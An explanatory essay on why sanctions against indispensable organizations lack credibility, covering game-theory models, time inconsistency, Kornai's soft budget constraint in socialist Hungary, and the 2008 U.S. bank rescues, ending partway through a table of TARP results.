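# Too big to fail and too big to jail: organizations and AI systems that cannot credibly be punished

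## What it means for a punishment not to be credible

A firm is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. The newer phrase "too big to jail" describes a firm that breaks the law and escapes the full penalty because the penalty would hurt too many bystanders. The government threatens to let reckless firms fail and to revoke the licenses of firms that break the law, but these threats don't work on firms that have good reason to doubt them. Most of the literature concerns banks, but the same problem can arise with any organization on which others depend, and even with software. If an office relies on one AI system for its daily work and finds that the system is causing harm, it has to consider what else would stop if it switched the system off.

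A *sanction* is any loss, from a fine to closure, that an *enforcer* can impose after a violation or a failure. The enforcer is whoever decides whether to impose it, usually a government, regulator or prosecutor but sometimes a customer. A threat to impose a sanction is *credible* if the enforcer would still want to carry it out after the violation or failure has happened.

### A game with two moves

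A simple model from game theory, the study of decisions that depend on what others decide, illustrates the problem. A firm first chooses whether to violate a rule. The enforcer sees what the firm has done and then chooses whether to punish it. Hamdani and Klement (2008) note in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that people commonly regard going out of business as a powerful threat, so let the punishment be closure. Suppose that the firm gains 4, in arbitrary units, by violating the rule and loses 20 if it is closed. Closure would also make the public lose 50, because customers lose a service, employees lose their jobs and other companies lose a supplier. But the public would gain 8 because closing the firm would deter others from future violations.

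| What happens | Firm | Public, no substitute | Public, good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm violates, enforcer lets it go | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm violates, enforcer closes it | 4 − 20 = −16 | 8 − 50 = −42 | 8 − 5 = +3 |

One solves such a game from the back. Once the firm has violated, the enforcer compares letting it go, which costs the public nothing further, with closing it, which leaves the public 42 worse off. The enforcer lets it go. The firm can work this out beforehand, so it compares a gain of 4 with a gain of nothing, and violates. Now give the customers a good *substitute*, meaning another supplier that can take over the firm's work quickly enough to limit the damage. The public cost of closure falls to 5. Closing the firm would leave the public 3 better off, the enforcer would do it, and the firm, facing a net loss of 16, obeys. No closure takes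 place. (The table omits the harm that the violation itself does. By the time the enforcer moves, that harm has happened whichever way the decision goes, so it cannot tip the decision.)

In general, a threat is credible when the value of future deterrence exceeds the *collateral damage*, the harm that a sanction does to people other than its target. The firm's own loss is not part of this condition, so if a legislature raised that loss from 20 to 200, the enforcer without a substitute would still let the firm go. A threat to close a firm can be credible even when closure would hurt the public more than the firm, though people often describe that imbalance as the problem. If deterrence were worth 60, the enforcer would close the firm despite a harm of 50 to the public and a loss of 20 to its owners.

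The firm's loss matters at the first move, where the threat has to outweigh the gain. The firm may not know how much damage the enforcer is prepared to accept, so it has to estimate the chance of closure. With 4 to gain and 20 to lose, it will obey if it puts that chance above one in five. The chance of closure is the chance that the violation comes to light multiplied by the chance that the enforcer then follows through. If only half of violations come to light, the firm must put the chance of follow-through above 40 percent before it will obey. Credibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a doubtful threat can still deter a violation that is easy to detect and not very profitable.

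A public cost like the 50 can arise because a fine also hurts people other than those who committed the crime. In *No Soul to Damn*, the law professor Coffee (1981) followed a large fine through a company and found four groups who end up bearing it. Shareholders lose money as the share price falls, and creditors are left with riskier bonds. Workers lose their jobs if the company cuts staff, and consumers pay more if it can raise prices. Coffee called this "overspill" and thought it was worse for each successive group, since shareholders may at least have profited from the crime. American prosecutors now call such effects collateral consequences.

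Coffee used overspill to explain why courts had been so lenient. In the electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, the average corporate offender paid $16,550. Between 1967 and 1970, when the maximum antitrust fine was $50,000 per count, the Justice Department asked for the maximum in fewer than a third of the cases it won. These figures are better evidence of leniency than of its cause. A $50,000 fine would not have led General Electric to lay anyone off, so fear for the workforce can explain only part of the leniency. Overspill is a better explanation when the penalty is large enough to threaten the company. In that case, Coffee writes, the company would tell politicians, unions and local leaders that plants may close, and members of Congress would write to the court and phone it.

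### Why an honest enforcer gives way

A threat can fail without bribery, ignorance or weak laws. The enforcer in the example has the legal power to close the firm and knows every number in the table. It gives way because it wants only what is best for the public. An official who cared about deterrence and ignored the 50 would close the firm, and firms that knew this would obey.

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, which means that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out once the event has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the standard source, and its plainest example is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people knew that the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting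 them will be sensible. So they build houses, and the army engineers then build the levees. The homeowners are like the violating firm, and refusing to build the levees is like the sanction that nobody expects.

The mathematics shows exactly what goes missing. In the two-period version, private people make a decision x₁ now and a decision x₂ later, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well society does. People choose x₁ partly according to the π₂ they expect; X₁ and X₂ denote the rules by which they respond. A government that chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives must take x₁ as given, and so it leaves this term out of its calculation:

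∂X₁/∂π₂ × [ ∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁) ]

The factor in front of the bracket measures how much the expected later policy changes the earlier private decision. The bracket measures how much that decision matters to society, both directly and through what people do afterwards. Choosing late gives as good a result as choosing in advance only if the factor or the bracket is zero. In the punishment game, x₁ is the decision to violate and π₂ is closure. These choices are yes-or-no, so derivatives do not strictly apply, but choosing late still leaves out the same effect. Expected closure would have changed the firm's decision and spared the public a violation.

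The enforcer in the example does look ahead, and counts the 8 that closure would gain by improving others' behavior, so short-sightedness has little to do with the problem. It can no longer count any effect on this firm's decision, because the firm has already made it. If the enforcer could have committed itself to closing the firm for disobeying before the firm moved, the firm would have obeyed, and the severe sanction would have done no harm because the enforcer would not have had to use it.

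Replacing policymakers with better ones would not remove the problem with discretion. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the problem is not that policymakers "are stupid or evil", and they assumed that everyone agrees on the goal and that policymakers know the size and timing of their policies' effects. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, stresses that the result requires neither a conflict of aims between a government and its citizens nor an unforeseen shock. Stokey's *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years* (2003) notes that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

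*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) lists fear of collateral harm as only one of several reasons why penalties fail to deter companies. Political allies protect important firms, large companies can outspend the agencies that pursue them, and responsibility inside a big organization is spread so widely that investigators struggle to find anyone to charge. An outsider who sees a light penalty cannot easily tell which of these reasons explains it.

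The enforcer may not know the true collateral damage, either, and the defendant has the most to say about it. Werle (2019), in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, notes that companies object when regulators officially list them as too big to fail, because the listing brings costs and closer supervision. But in closed-door talks with prosecutors, powerful companies often argue that harsh punishment would devastate the economy. Werle concludes that being too big to jail is a measure of political and economic power, and that no fixed list or objective test determines which companies qualify. This goes somewhat too far, since closing some companies would plainly do more damage than closing others, but it is a good reason not to take the figure of 50 on trust.

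### What can move the two sides

Punishing an organization does less collateral damage when others can take over its work, so size alone is a poor guide to whether the punishment is credible. A very large retailer with several nearby rivals may be easier to close than a small company that makes the only approved version of an aircraft part. Werle's examples outside banking include defense and intelligence contractors, logistics companies, and firms that provide unique services to telecommunications networks or financial markets. The government has also been reluctant to indict any of the four remaining large accounting firms, because the regulation of securities markets depends on them and each closure would leave fewer substitutes for the next firm.

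A firm can increase the collateral damage from its own punishment, for example by borrowing. High debt is the main cause of financial distress, according to research cited in *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, & Capital Structure*, a law article on whether officials should reduce a company's liability to spare others. A company with large reserves can absorb a fine that would push an indebted competitor toward bankruptcy, which would lead to layoffs and leave suppliers unpaid. If officials are lenient with the indebted company for this reason, they reward the borrowing that made it fragile.

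An enforcer could compromise by imposing a partial sanction. Suppose that a ban on new business would cause the firm in the example a loss of 5 and the public a loss of 3, while providing deterrence worth 4. The enforcer would impose the ban because the deterrence is worth more than the public's loss, and the firm would obey because it stands to gain only 4 from a violation. But this works only if violations are nearly always detected. If the chance of detection is 50%, the firm's expected loss falls to 2.5, and it commits the violation.

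Werle works through a case of this kind with more realistic figures. The managers of a bank that the government has already rescued once can earn $500 million from an illegal service, with a 10 percent chance that the government finds out and prosecutes. A fine would have to be $5 billion to wipe out the expected profit. But the managers know that regulators believe a fine of $2 billion or more would endanger the bank and with it the financial system, so they conclude that $2 billion is the most they would ever pay. That makes the expected fine $200 million and the expected profit from breaking the law $300 million.

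Coffee described a similar ceiling in 1981, which he called the "deterrence trap". If a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime and has an 8 percent risk of getting caught, it would need to face a fine of $12.5 million, which is more than it has. This ceiling is set by the company's wealth and matters most for small firms. In Werle's example, the ceiling is the amount of damage the public will tolerate, and a bank can reach it while it still has money left. Instead of relying on fines, Werle would have prosecutors insist on changes to how the company runs, put an independent monitor inside it, and charge the people responsible.

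Repetition affects the value of deterrence, because an enforcer who expects to deal with many firms has a reputation to protect. The 8 in the example summarizes what that reputation is worth. Suppose closing the firm would improve the conduct of others by 2 a year, starting next year, and the enforcer values each year at 0.8 of the one before. Those improvements are then worth 8 in total. For the same 2 a year to outweigh a public cost of 50, the enforcer would have to value each year at more than 0.96 of the one before. That is a lot of patience to expect from an official who may change jobs before most of the benefits arrive.

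Even a patient enforcer may not gain a reputation for toughness, because the repeated game also has a stable outcome in which the enforcer never punishes and every firm knows it. A reputation earned by punishing firms that could be closed with little harm is also weak evidence of how the enforcer will treat *systemic firms*, those whose sudden closure would disrupt many others. The relevant evidence is its record with systemic firms, and such cases are rare.

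The remaining option is to bind policymakers with rules. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anybody could see a deviation, and they suggested that Congress might legislate them with a two-year delay before they took effect. The idea long influenced monetary policy, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s back to it. It is poorly suited to systemic firms, because Kydland and Prescott would have made rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations", and almost anyone would call the imminent collapse of a systemic firm an emergency.

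Rules can also move discretion from one office to another without removing it. In the United States, certain penalties automatically exclude an offender from government contracts. This rule binds the contracting office, but prosecutors decide whether it applies. Werle observes that they take care to avoid those penalties when the exclusion would disrupt the government's own operations.

The alternative is to leave the enforcer free to choose but change the situation it will face. *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail*, from the American Action Forum, contrasts promises of no rescue with measures that would make a rescue unnecessary, such as strict capital rules and prepared procedures for an orderly failure. *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2016) reaches a related conclusion. In its model, private markets are efficient on their own, but a benevolent government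 that cannot commit itself will rescue firms to avoid the costs of bankruptcy, and the rescues create inefficiency. The paper finds that powers to rewrite a failing firm's contracts in an orderly way help, but that the government also needs to limit firms' borrowing and tax their size. In the game, these measures lower the 50 before anyone makes a move.

### Failing, prosecuting and paying

People use "too big to fail" loosely for three different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

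A firm that the government cannot let fail may have broken no law. The punishment is for insolvency, and the government imposes it by refusing a rescue. Planners in socialist Hungary had to choose whether to do so whenever a failing project needed more money, and Western governments faced the same choice with their largest banks in 2008. If creditors and managers expect a rescue that no law promises, the firm has an *implicit guarantee*. The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Capital*, a comment on rules for large American banks, describes how banks profit from this guarantee. Policymakers announce that a bank in trouble will go through a restructuring prepared in advance, but in a crisis this untested procedure looks more dangerous than a bailout. Creditors anticipate this and lend to the largest banks at lower interest rates, so the banks benefit years before any bailout.

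The guarantee also changes what the bank does with the money. *Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A firm that pays its own losses would decline a bet with even odds of winning 10 or losing 12, because it expects to lose 1. If the public will cover the 12, the firm expects to gain 5 and accepts the bet, leaving the public with an expected loss of 6. A prosecutor would have nothing to charge, because the firm has broken no rule.

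A firm that the government cannot fully prosecute may be financially sound. Its finances become an issue only because a conviction would have further consequences, such as the loss of its license or its right to sell to the government. In bank cases, being too big to jail is hard to separate from being too big to fail, because the government hesitates to indict a bank that it would have to rescue. The best-known example is the 2012 settlement with HSBC over money laundering. The difference is clearer with a defense contractor, which may be solvent and need no rescue, yet the government cannot exclude it from contracts because the armed forces have no other supplier.

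A firm that is merely rich enough to pay any fine poses a simpler problem. Admati and her co-authors describe companies whose shareholders treat penalties as a "cost of doing business", because the profit from misconduct exceeds what the company can expect to pay. They cite an estimate that the largest violations of the Clean Air Act remain profitable even after the fines. The threat in these cases is credible, because the enforcer imposes the fine and the company pays it, but the fine is too small. If the enforcer could double the fine without hurting anyone but the owners, collateral damage does not justify leniency, and the case calls for a higher fine or better detection.

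Higher fines may still achieve less than hoped. In Admati and colleagues' model, shareholders respond to a larger fine by changing the manager's pay so that misconduct remains attractive, which can undo much or all of the benefit. The model assumes that enforcement is too weak to make misconduct unprofitable, so it does not show that a large enough fine would fail. But an enforcer who keeps raising the fine on a systemic firm will eventually reach the level in Werle's example, where a further increase would endanger people who had no part in the offense.

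## State-owned firms in Hungary and the soft budget constraint

In socialist Hungary the state owned most of industry. It also appointed managers, collected taxes, set many prices and ran the banks, so it had every power it needed to close a failing firm. A 1968 reform gave managers more freedom and a stake in their firm's profit. Yet firms that lost money year after year stayed open. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this problem the *soft budget constraint* and offered an explanation for it in lectures in 1976 and in his book *Economics of Shortage* (1980).

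A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must eventually cover its costs from what it sells. It may borrow, but if its debts keep growing faster than its sales, lenders will at some point refuse to lend more and the firm will go bankrupt. The constraint is soft if the firm expects somebody else to cover its losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) describes the constraint as softer the more likely a manager thinks outside help is. He mainly had in mind help from a paternalistic state.

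In a later study also titled *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) argues that the problem develops once people come to expect rescues, rather than from a single rescue.

Kornai identified four ways of softening the constraint. Suppose a factory spends 110 forints on a pair of shoes and sells it for 100. The state can pay the factory a subsidy of 10 or reduce its taxes by 10. The state bank can lend it 10 and not insist on repayment. Or the price office can raise the official price to 110, so that customers cover the loss. Managers who can count on such help have little reason to cut costs and good reason to spend their time lobbying the ministry.

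The ministry had reasons to give way. Closing the factory would put people out of work in a country whose government promised full employment. Because shortages were chronic, the factory's customers might also find no other supplier.

### Profits before and after redistribution

Kornai and the economist Ágnes Matits tested the idea on the accounts of every state-owned firm in Hungary from 1975 to 1980. In 1980 there were 1,636 firms, with 113 balance-sheet items for each. For each firm they calculated an "original" profit, the profit it would have made that year without taxes, subsidies or exemptions. They compared this with its profit after all taxes and subsidies, and divided both by the firm's assets to get a rate of profitability.

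In 1980 the correlation between the two measures was 0.22 across all state firms and practically zero in industry. It would have been 1 if the state had simply taxed every firm's profit at the same rate. An industrial firm's performance before the state intervened was therefore almost no guide to its performance afterwards. The method of calculation does not explain the low figure, because the same method gave 0.73 for state farms. Kornai and Matits suggest that those farms behaved differently because they worked alongside cooperatives and private plots that pursued profit.

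The state used taxes and subsidies to redistribute profit, mostly from strong firms to weak ones. In 1980, 24 percent of firms (about 390) made a loss before taxes and subsidies, but only 0.18 percent (about three) made one afterward. Before redistribution, 168 firms had profitability above 30 percent, and only eight still did afterward. Subsidies equaled 109 percent of all profit before redistribution, and taxes equaled 128 percent. Profitable firms therefore paid for much of the rescue of the others, and their managers gained little from making a profit.

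Closure did not depend on losses either. More than a fifth of the firms made an original loss throughout the period, but over five years the state closed or merged only 6.5 percent of all firms, and these were often the more profitable ones. In light industry, the firms that were about to disappear in 1978 had an average original profitability of 21.5 percent, against 8.8 percent for the survivors. The state was quite willing to close firms. But a sanction deters only if it is more likely to fall on those who misbehave, and managers did not make their firms any safer by reducing losses.

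Investment followed a similar pattern. It was never positively correlated with the original profitability of earlier years, but its correlation with profitability after redistribution reached 0.30 in some years. A correlation of that size is hard to dismiss with so many firms in the sample, though Kornai and Matits treat it as no relationship. It does little to weaken their argument, because profit after redistribution is what the state had decided to leave the firm.

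State-set prices are a more serious difficulty. If the state fixes the price of bread below what it costs to bake, every bakery makes an original loss, however well its manager runs it, and the subsidy pays for the government's own policy. Kornai and Matits could not separate such cases from rescues. They answered that this didn't matter for their question, because in both cases the manager learns that his profit depends on officials. That is a fair answer about expectations, but nobody can tell from these figures how many of the 390 loss-making firms were badly run. The study also covers only subsidies and taxes. If the state was equally generous with credit and prices, budgets were softer than the figures suggest.

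The researchers had expected the 1968 reform to harden budgets somewhat, but they found no sign that it had, even in 1980, after several years of official announcements that financial conditions would become stricter.

### Why a lender refinances a bad project

A paternalistic state may rescue a firm because it feels responsible for the firm. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that a lender interested only in money can also rescue one. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) gives a short version of their model that can be followed with simple numbers.

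A manager without capital asks a lender for 1 to start a project. A good project is finished after one period and returns, say, 1.5. A bad project returns nothing unless the lender puts in another 1, after which it returns 1.3. The manager knows which kind he has, but the lender finds out only after spending the first 1. The lender collects the whole return. The manager benefits privately if the project is finished, for example through a better reputation, and suffers if the lender abandons it.

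| A bad project | Before the lender has spent anything | After it has spent the first 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Still to pay | 2 | 1 |
| Return if completed | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Gain from going ahead | −0.7 | +0.3 |

Nobody would knowingly start such a project. But once the first 1 is spent, the lender can stop and lose 1 or continue and lose only 0.7 overall, so it continues. Managers foresee this and submit their bad projects along with the good ones. This is the same time inconsistency problem, with a lender in place of the enforcer.

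The lender can foresee this too, and it may still lend. It earns 0.5 on each good project and loses 0.7 on each bad one, so lending is profitable if more than about 58 percent of applicants have good projects. Below that share it lends to no one, so even good projects go unfunded. If it could commit to not lending the second 1, managers with bad projects would stay away and it could fund every good one.

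### How dispersed lenders harden the constraint

Dewatripont and Maskin asked why soft budgets were a greater problem in centralized economies than in market ones, since private lenders also hate to lose a first loan. They argued that in a market economy the lender who made the first loan often cannot make the second and has to bring in another lender.

Suppose that there are two lenders with 1 each, instead of a state bank with 2. The 1.3 depends on supervision. If the first lender supervises the manager closely, at a cost of 0.3, the finished project brings in 1.6 on average, compared with 0.9 without supervision. A single lender would pay the 0.3 to gain 0.7, which leaves it with the 1.3.

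With two lenders, the second cannot observe how closely the first supervises the project, so it can only ask for a fixed share of the earnings. A supervised project earns 1.6, so the second lender needs 62.5 percent to recover the 1 it lends. That leaves the first lender with 37.5 percent of the 0.7 that supervision adds, or about 0.26, which is less than the 0.3 that supervision costs. The first lender therefore does not supervise, and the project earns only 0.9. The second lender would lose money even if it took all of that, so it refuses to lend. The first lender then abandons bad projects, so managers who have one do not apply.

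Decentralized credit works here as a commitment device. The two lenders are no stricter than the state bank and would refinance if they could agree on terms, but the manager knows they can't, so he believes their threat to refuse a second loan. This discipline would disappear if the lenders merged, or if a government brought them together and guaranteed the second loan.

This discipline also blocks some projects that are slow but worth doing. Suppose a project also needs 1 in each of two periods, but brings in 2.4 with supervision and 1.95 without. A single lender supervises, since the extra 0.45 exceeds the 0.3 cost of supervision, and makes a profit of 0.1 after all costs. With two lenders, the second needs about 42 percent of the proceeds to recover its 1. The first keeps 58 percent of the extra 0.45, which is again about 0.26, so it does not supervise. The project then brings in 1.95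 for an outlay of 2, so the first lender turns it down at the start. Dewatripont and Maskin accepted that dispersed credit favours quick returns too much. They saw a similar contrast between British and American finance, with its many arm's-length investors, and the German and Japanese systems, in which large banks stayed with a firm for years.

### A helper who cares about the recipient

The economist James Buchanan had described a related problem in 1975 that he called the Samaritan's dilemma. A Samaritan decides whether to help a person in need, and that person decides whether to work. The table shows each side's outcomes, ranked from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the Samaritan's number first.

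| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |

The Samaritan does better by helping, whether the recipient works (4 rather than 2) or stays idle (3 rather than 1). The recipient knows that help will come and prefers to receive it without working, so they end up in the bottom right corner, although the Samaritan would prefer the bottom left. A promise to help only if the recipient works would get them there if the recipient believed it, because working with help is worth 3 to him and idleness without help only 1. But once the recipient has stayed idle and is hungry, keeping the promise would give the Samaritan his worst outcome in the table.

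The Samaritan gives way because he cares about the recipient, while the lender refinances the manager because it wants its money back, and would do so even if it despised him. The two problems therefore respond to different remedies. The lender would sell the half-finished project if it could get 1.1 for it, since finishing it would bring only 0.3 after the second payment, and the manager's distress would not affect the decision. Selling the recipient's tools would not make a Samaritan more willing to let him starve. Dividing the money between two lenders can harden the constraint, but a hungry man facing two Samaritans can appeal to either. Each might wait for the other to pay, but neither wants him to go without.

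A government that owns a failing factory usually has money in it that it would like to recover, and also cares, or has to appear to care, about the people who work there.

### Paternalism, politics or lack of commitment

Economists disagree about which of these motives kept Hungarian firms from closing. Kornai stressed the politics of a system that would not tolerate unemployment and the firm's close relationship with the authorities above it, which he compared to a child's relationship with its parents. Maskin and Xu give priority to the inability to commit, partly because, they write, nobody had yet developed a full political theory. They also show that their model can include political motives. Suppose finishing a project would return only 0.8 in money, but the government values the jobs it saves at 0.4. Finishing is then worth 1.2 to the government, which is more than the cost of 1, so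 it pays where a commercial lender would have stopped.

The commitment account fits some of the Hungarian evidence poorly. In the model, the state makes a new payment only if it will bring back more than it costs, ignoring money already spent. Firms that lost money every year with no prospect of improvement failed this test but survived. The model also doesn't explain why the state closed firms that were more profitable than average. Kornai's account, in which a firm's survival depended on its standing with officials, fits these facts better.

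The account does better at explaining why reform failed. According to Maskin and Xu, neither abandoning central planning nor making state firms compete for customers will harden budgets as long as a single authority controls finance. The 1968 reform was such a change, giving managers more autonomy without changing who controlled finance, and Kornai and Matits found no hardening afterwards. But someone who blamed paternalism would have predicted the same result. The state was still paternalistic after the reform, so the Hungarian case cannot settle the dispute.

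Officials may also keep funding a failing state firm to protect their own bonuses, even without compassion for the firm or any hope of getting the money back. *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev 2017) describes an official who supervises a state firm on behalf of a politician. The politician wants good results but cannot observe the firm directly, so he pays the official a bonus if the firm succeeds. If an investment the official approved fails, this suggests that the firm is a bad one and that the state should sell or close it. But selling or closing it would reveal the failure to the politician, and the official would certainly lose his bonus. If he puts in more public money, there is some chance that the firm recovers and he gets the bonus after all, so he does this even when the public can expect to lose. The politician understands this but keeps the bonus because he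 still needs officials to try to choose good firms in the first place.

All of these motives can operate at once, and the two sides of the debate eventually wrote a survey together, *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003). The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Breaking up a state bank helps if the problem is that one lender can always afford the second payment, but it helps much less if a minister can pay the subsidy out of the budget or press the new private banks to lend.

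### What changed after 1989

Guriev points out that in a market economy a soft lender may go bankrupt and its owners lose their money. In a Soviet-type economy the state owned both lender and borrower, so firms' losses ended up in the public budget. During the last years of the Soviet Union, the budget deficit rose from nothing to 30 percent of national income. Falling oil prices and the anti-alcohol campaign, two popular explanations, account for only one or two percentage points each. Guriev attributes most of the rest to the government's inability to stop supporting the defense, energy and agricultural sectors.

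Hungary tried to harden budgets by law. Under a bankruptcy act that came into force in 1992, the managers of any firm with a debt more than 90 days overdue had to file for bankruptcy, even if no creditor asked them to. This was the kind of rule Kydland and Prescott recommended, since it left officials nothing to decide. Thousands of firms filed in the first year, some of which could probably have recovered, and parliament removed the automatic trigger in 1993. Although manufacturers' budgets became harder, the government repeatedly put new capital into the large state-owned banks, which had lent to many of these firms, so the banks' budgets stayed soft.

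Harder budgets did not always make state firms perform well. Frydman, Gray, Hessel and Rapaczynski compared state and privatized firms in Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic in a 2000 study. State firms had weaker sales and were less willing to pay what they owed, and they mainly left state creditors unpaid. The economists concluded that financial discipline could not make up for the lack of a private owner.

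In the surveys that Guriev cites, productivity rose after privatization in the large majority of cases around the world, with Russia and the Czech Republic as possible exceptions. Privatized firms in Russia at first lagged behind those the state had kept, but they caught up after a few years and overtook them in the early 2000s, when the government adopted a cautious budget policy. The timing suggests that private ownership improved performance only once the state had stopped supporting its own firms. This is weak evidence by itself, because Russia was also recovering from the 1998 financial crisis and benefiting from higher oil prices.

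In Guriev's model, private firms can look worse than they are. A state firm that expects a rescue can pay more for capital and labor. This raises costs for its private competitors, in effect taxing them for rescues they will never receive. Private firms close when they fail, but failed state firms get another chance and may grow. After some years, the surviving state firms can be larger and more profitable than the surviving private ones, even if the state firms' managers are less efficient. Voters who see this may turn against privatization, which keeps state ownership and the rescues in place.

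Soft budgets also outlasted socialism where closures would still hurt the public. In a 2009 study, Kornai examined Hungarian hospitals. They overspent and ran up debts, and each level of the health system passed the burden to the one above it. Privatization had given shoe factories' customers other places to buy shoes, but a patient who needs an operation may have only one hospital within reach.

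## The bank rescues of 2008

Unlike Hungarian factories, American banks had private owners and often failed. Between 1980 and 1994, more than 1,600 of them closed or needed help from the deposit insurer. But when one of the largest ran out of money, regulators rescued its creditors, and by 2008 lenders had been able to observe this for more than twenty years.

### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets, had grown quickly by lending to oil and gas companies. It had bought many of these loans from a reckless Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Illinois law did not allow branches, so Continental had few ordinary savers and borrowed from large investors who could withdraw their money at short notice. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, insured deposits made up about 15 percent of its liabilities. In May 1984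 rumors of bankruptcy started a run, and within ten days the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits up to $100,000. It could have closed Continental, paid the insured depositors and left everyone else to wait for the proceeds of liquidation. Instead it promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, whatever the amount. When the run resumed that summer, the FDIC bought $4.5 billion of bad loans, put in $1 billion of capital and took an 80 percent stake. Shareholders lost almost everything, and the regulators removed the top managers and the board. The rescue cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

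The regulators' main argument was that Continental's failure would harm other banks. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter of its history of the period, reports that almost 2,300 smaller banks had money in Continental. For 66 of them the amount exceeded their equity, and for another 113 it was at least half their equity. Staff of the House Banking Committee objected that these figures ignored deposit insurance and what the banks would recover when Continental's assets were sold. The FDIC's chairman, William Isaac, replied that the small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion, that some would have failed, and that the rest of their money would have been frozen for a long time. The staff had a point about recoveries, since the FDIC's eventual loss was only about 3 percent of Continental's assets, but a bank can fail while waiting for money it will eventually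 get back.

Regulators had already backed down from a much milder sanction two years earlier. In 1982 the heads of the Federal Reserve and of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, urged Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. Isaac remembered the directors answering that "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame", and the regulators did not force the change.

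At a congressional hearing in September 1984, the Comptroller, C. T. Conover, admitted that he had no way to liquidate any of the country's eleven largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that there was now a new kind of bank, "too big to fail". The Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* traces the idea to the 1972 rescue of the Bank of the Commonwealth, but Conover had now stated it in public, and investors reacted. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that share prices rose at banks that investors thought were covered and fell at those left out.

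Congress tried to limit such rescues in 1991 with a law that required the FDIC to deal with a failed bank in the cheapest way, even if uninsured depositors lost money. The law allowed an exception for systemic risk, but only with two-thirds majorities on the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve and the agreement of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. Uninsured depositors went unprotected in 19 percent of failures and assisted rescues from 1986 to 1991, and in 62 percent from 1992 to 1994. An economist quoted by the FDIC concluded that the law had "substantially reduced the likelihood" of future bailouts of large banks. But no bank as large as those that got into trouble in 2008 failed in those years, so the figures showed only that the government would let uninsured depositors at smaller banks lose money.

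### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

Bear Stearns, an investment bank with about $400 billion in assets, depended on short-term loans. On March 13, 2008, it told the Federal Reserve that it would run out of cash the next day. Weinberg's *Support for Specific Institutions* describes what followed. On Friday the Fed lent Bear $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase, and on Sunday JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm. To make the purchase possible, the Fed lent $28.82 billion to a company it had set up to take over $30 billion of Bear's hard-to-sell assets. JPMorgan would absorb the first $1.15 billion of losses on those assets and the Fed would absorb the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). Bear's lenders lost nothing, and its shareholders eventually received $10 a share, a small fraction of the price a year earlier.

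The Fed had not lent to a firm of this kind since the 1930s. Lenders to the other investment banks now had a recent precedent to rely on.

Six months later Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, was close to collapse. Officials spent a weekend trying to persuade the heads of other big financial firms to save it, and failed. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15. The next day a money market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that it could no longer pay investors the usual $1 a share. Investors pulled out of similar funds, which then had to sell the short-term debt that companies use to finance their daily business. The Treasury had to guarantee money market funds to stop the withdrawals.

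Officials may not have meant Lehman's bankruptcy as a punishment. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that a rescue was impossible because Lehman lacked enough collateral for a loan, the Associated Press (2010) reported. Lehman's former chief executive said that regulators could have saved the firm and refused. On the day of the bankruptcy, the Fed lent $28 billion to Lehman's securities-dealing subsidiary under a program open to all major dealers, but that loan does not settle whether the parent company had enough collateral. If Bernanke was right, Lehman's creditors lost money because the government could not help them, and other firms' creditors had little reason to think that it would refuse a rescue that was possible.

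On September 16, 2008, the Fed opened an $85 billion credit line for American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. An AIG subsidiary had sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a debt goes bad, and many of them covered mortgage securities. As these securities lost value, the buyers of the swaps demanded collateral that AIG did not have. In return for the credit, the government took 79.9 percent of the company.

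Congress then created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with $700 billion to spend, and the Treasury used part of it to buy shares in hundreds of banks. Citigroup received $20 billion from TARP in November and government protection against unusually large losses on $306 billion of its assets. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), the Fed gave specially tailored help to four firms, Bear Stearns, AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America, because it considered them too big to fail. The Fed's emergency lending, most of it through programs open to many firms, peaked at $710 billion in November 2008.

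### What the government got back

The government recovered most of the money. The table shows the final accounts of TARP, which the Congressional Budget Office published after the last investment ended (CBO 2024).

| TARP spending | Paid out ($ billion) | Final result ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital for banks | 205 | gain of 16 |
| Extra help for Citigroup and Bank of America | 40 | gain of 8 |
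| AIG | 68 | cost of 15 |
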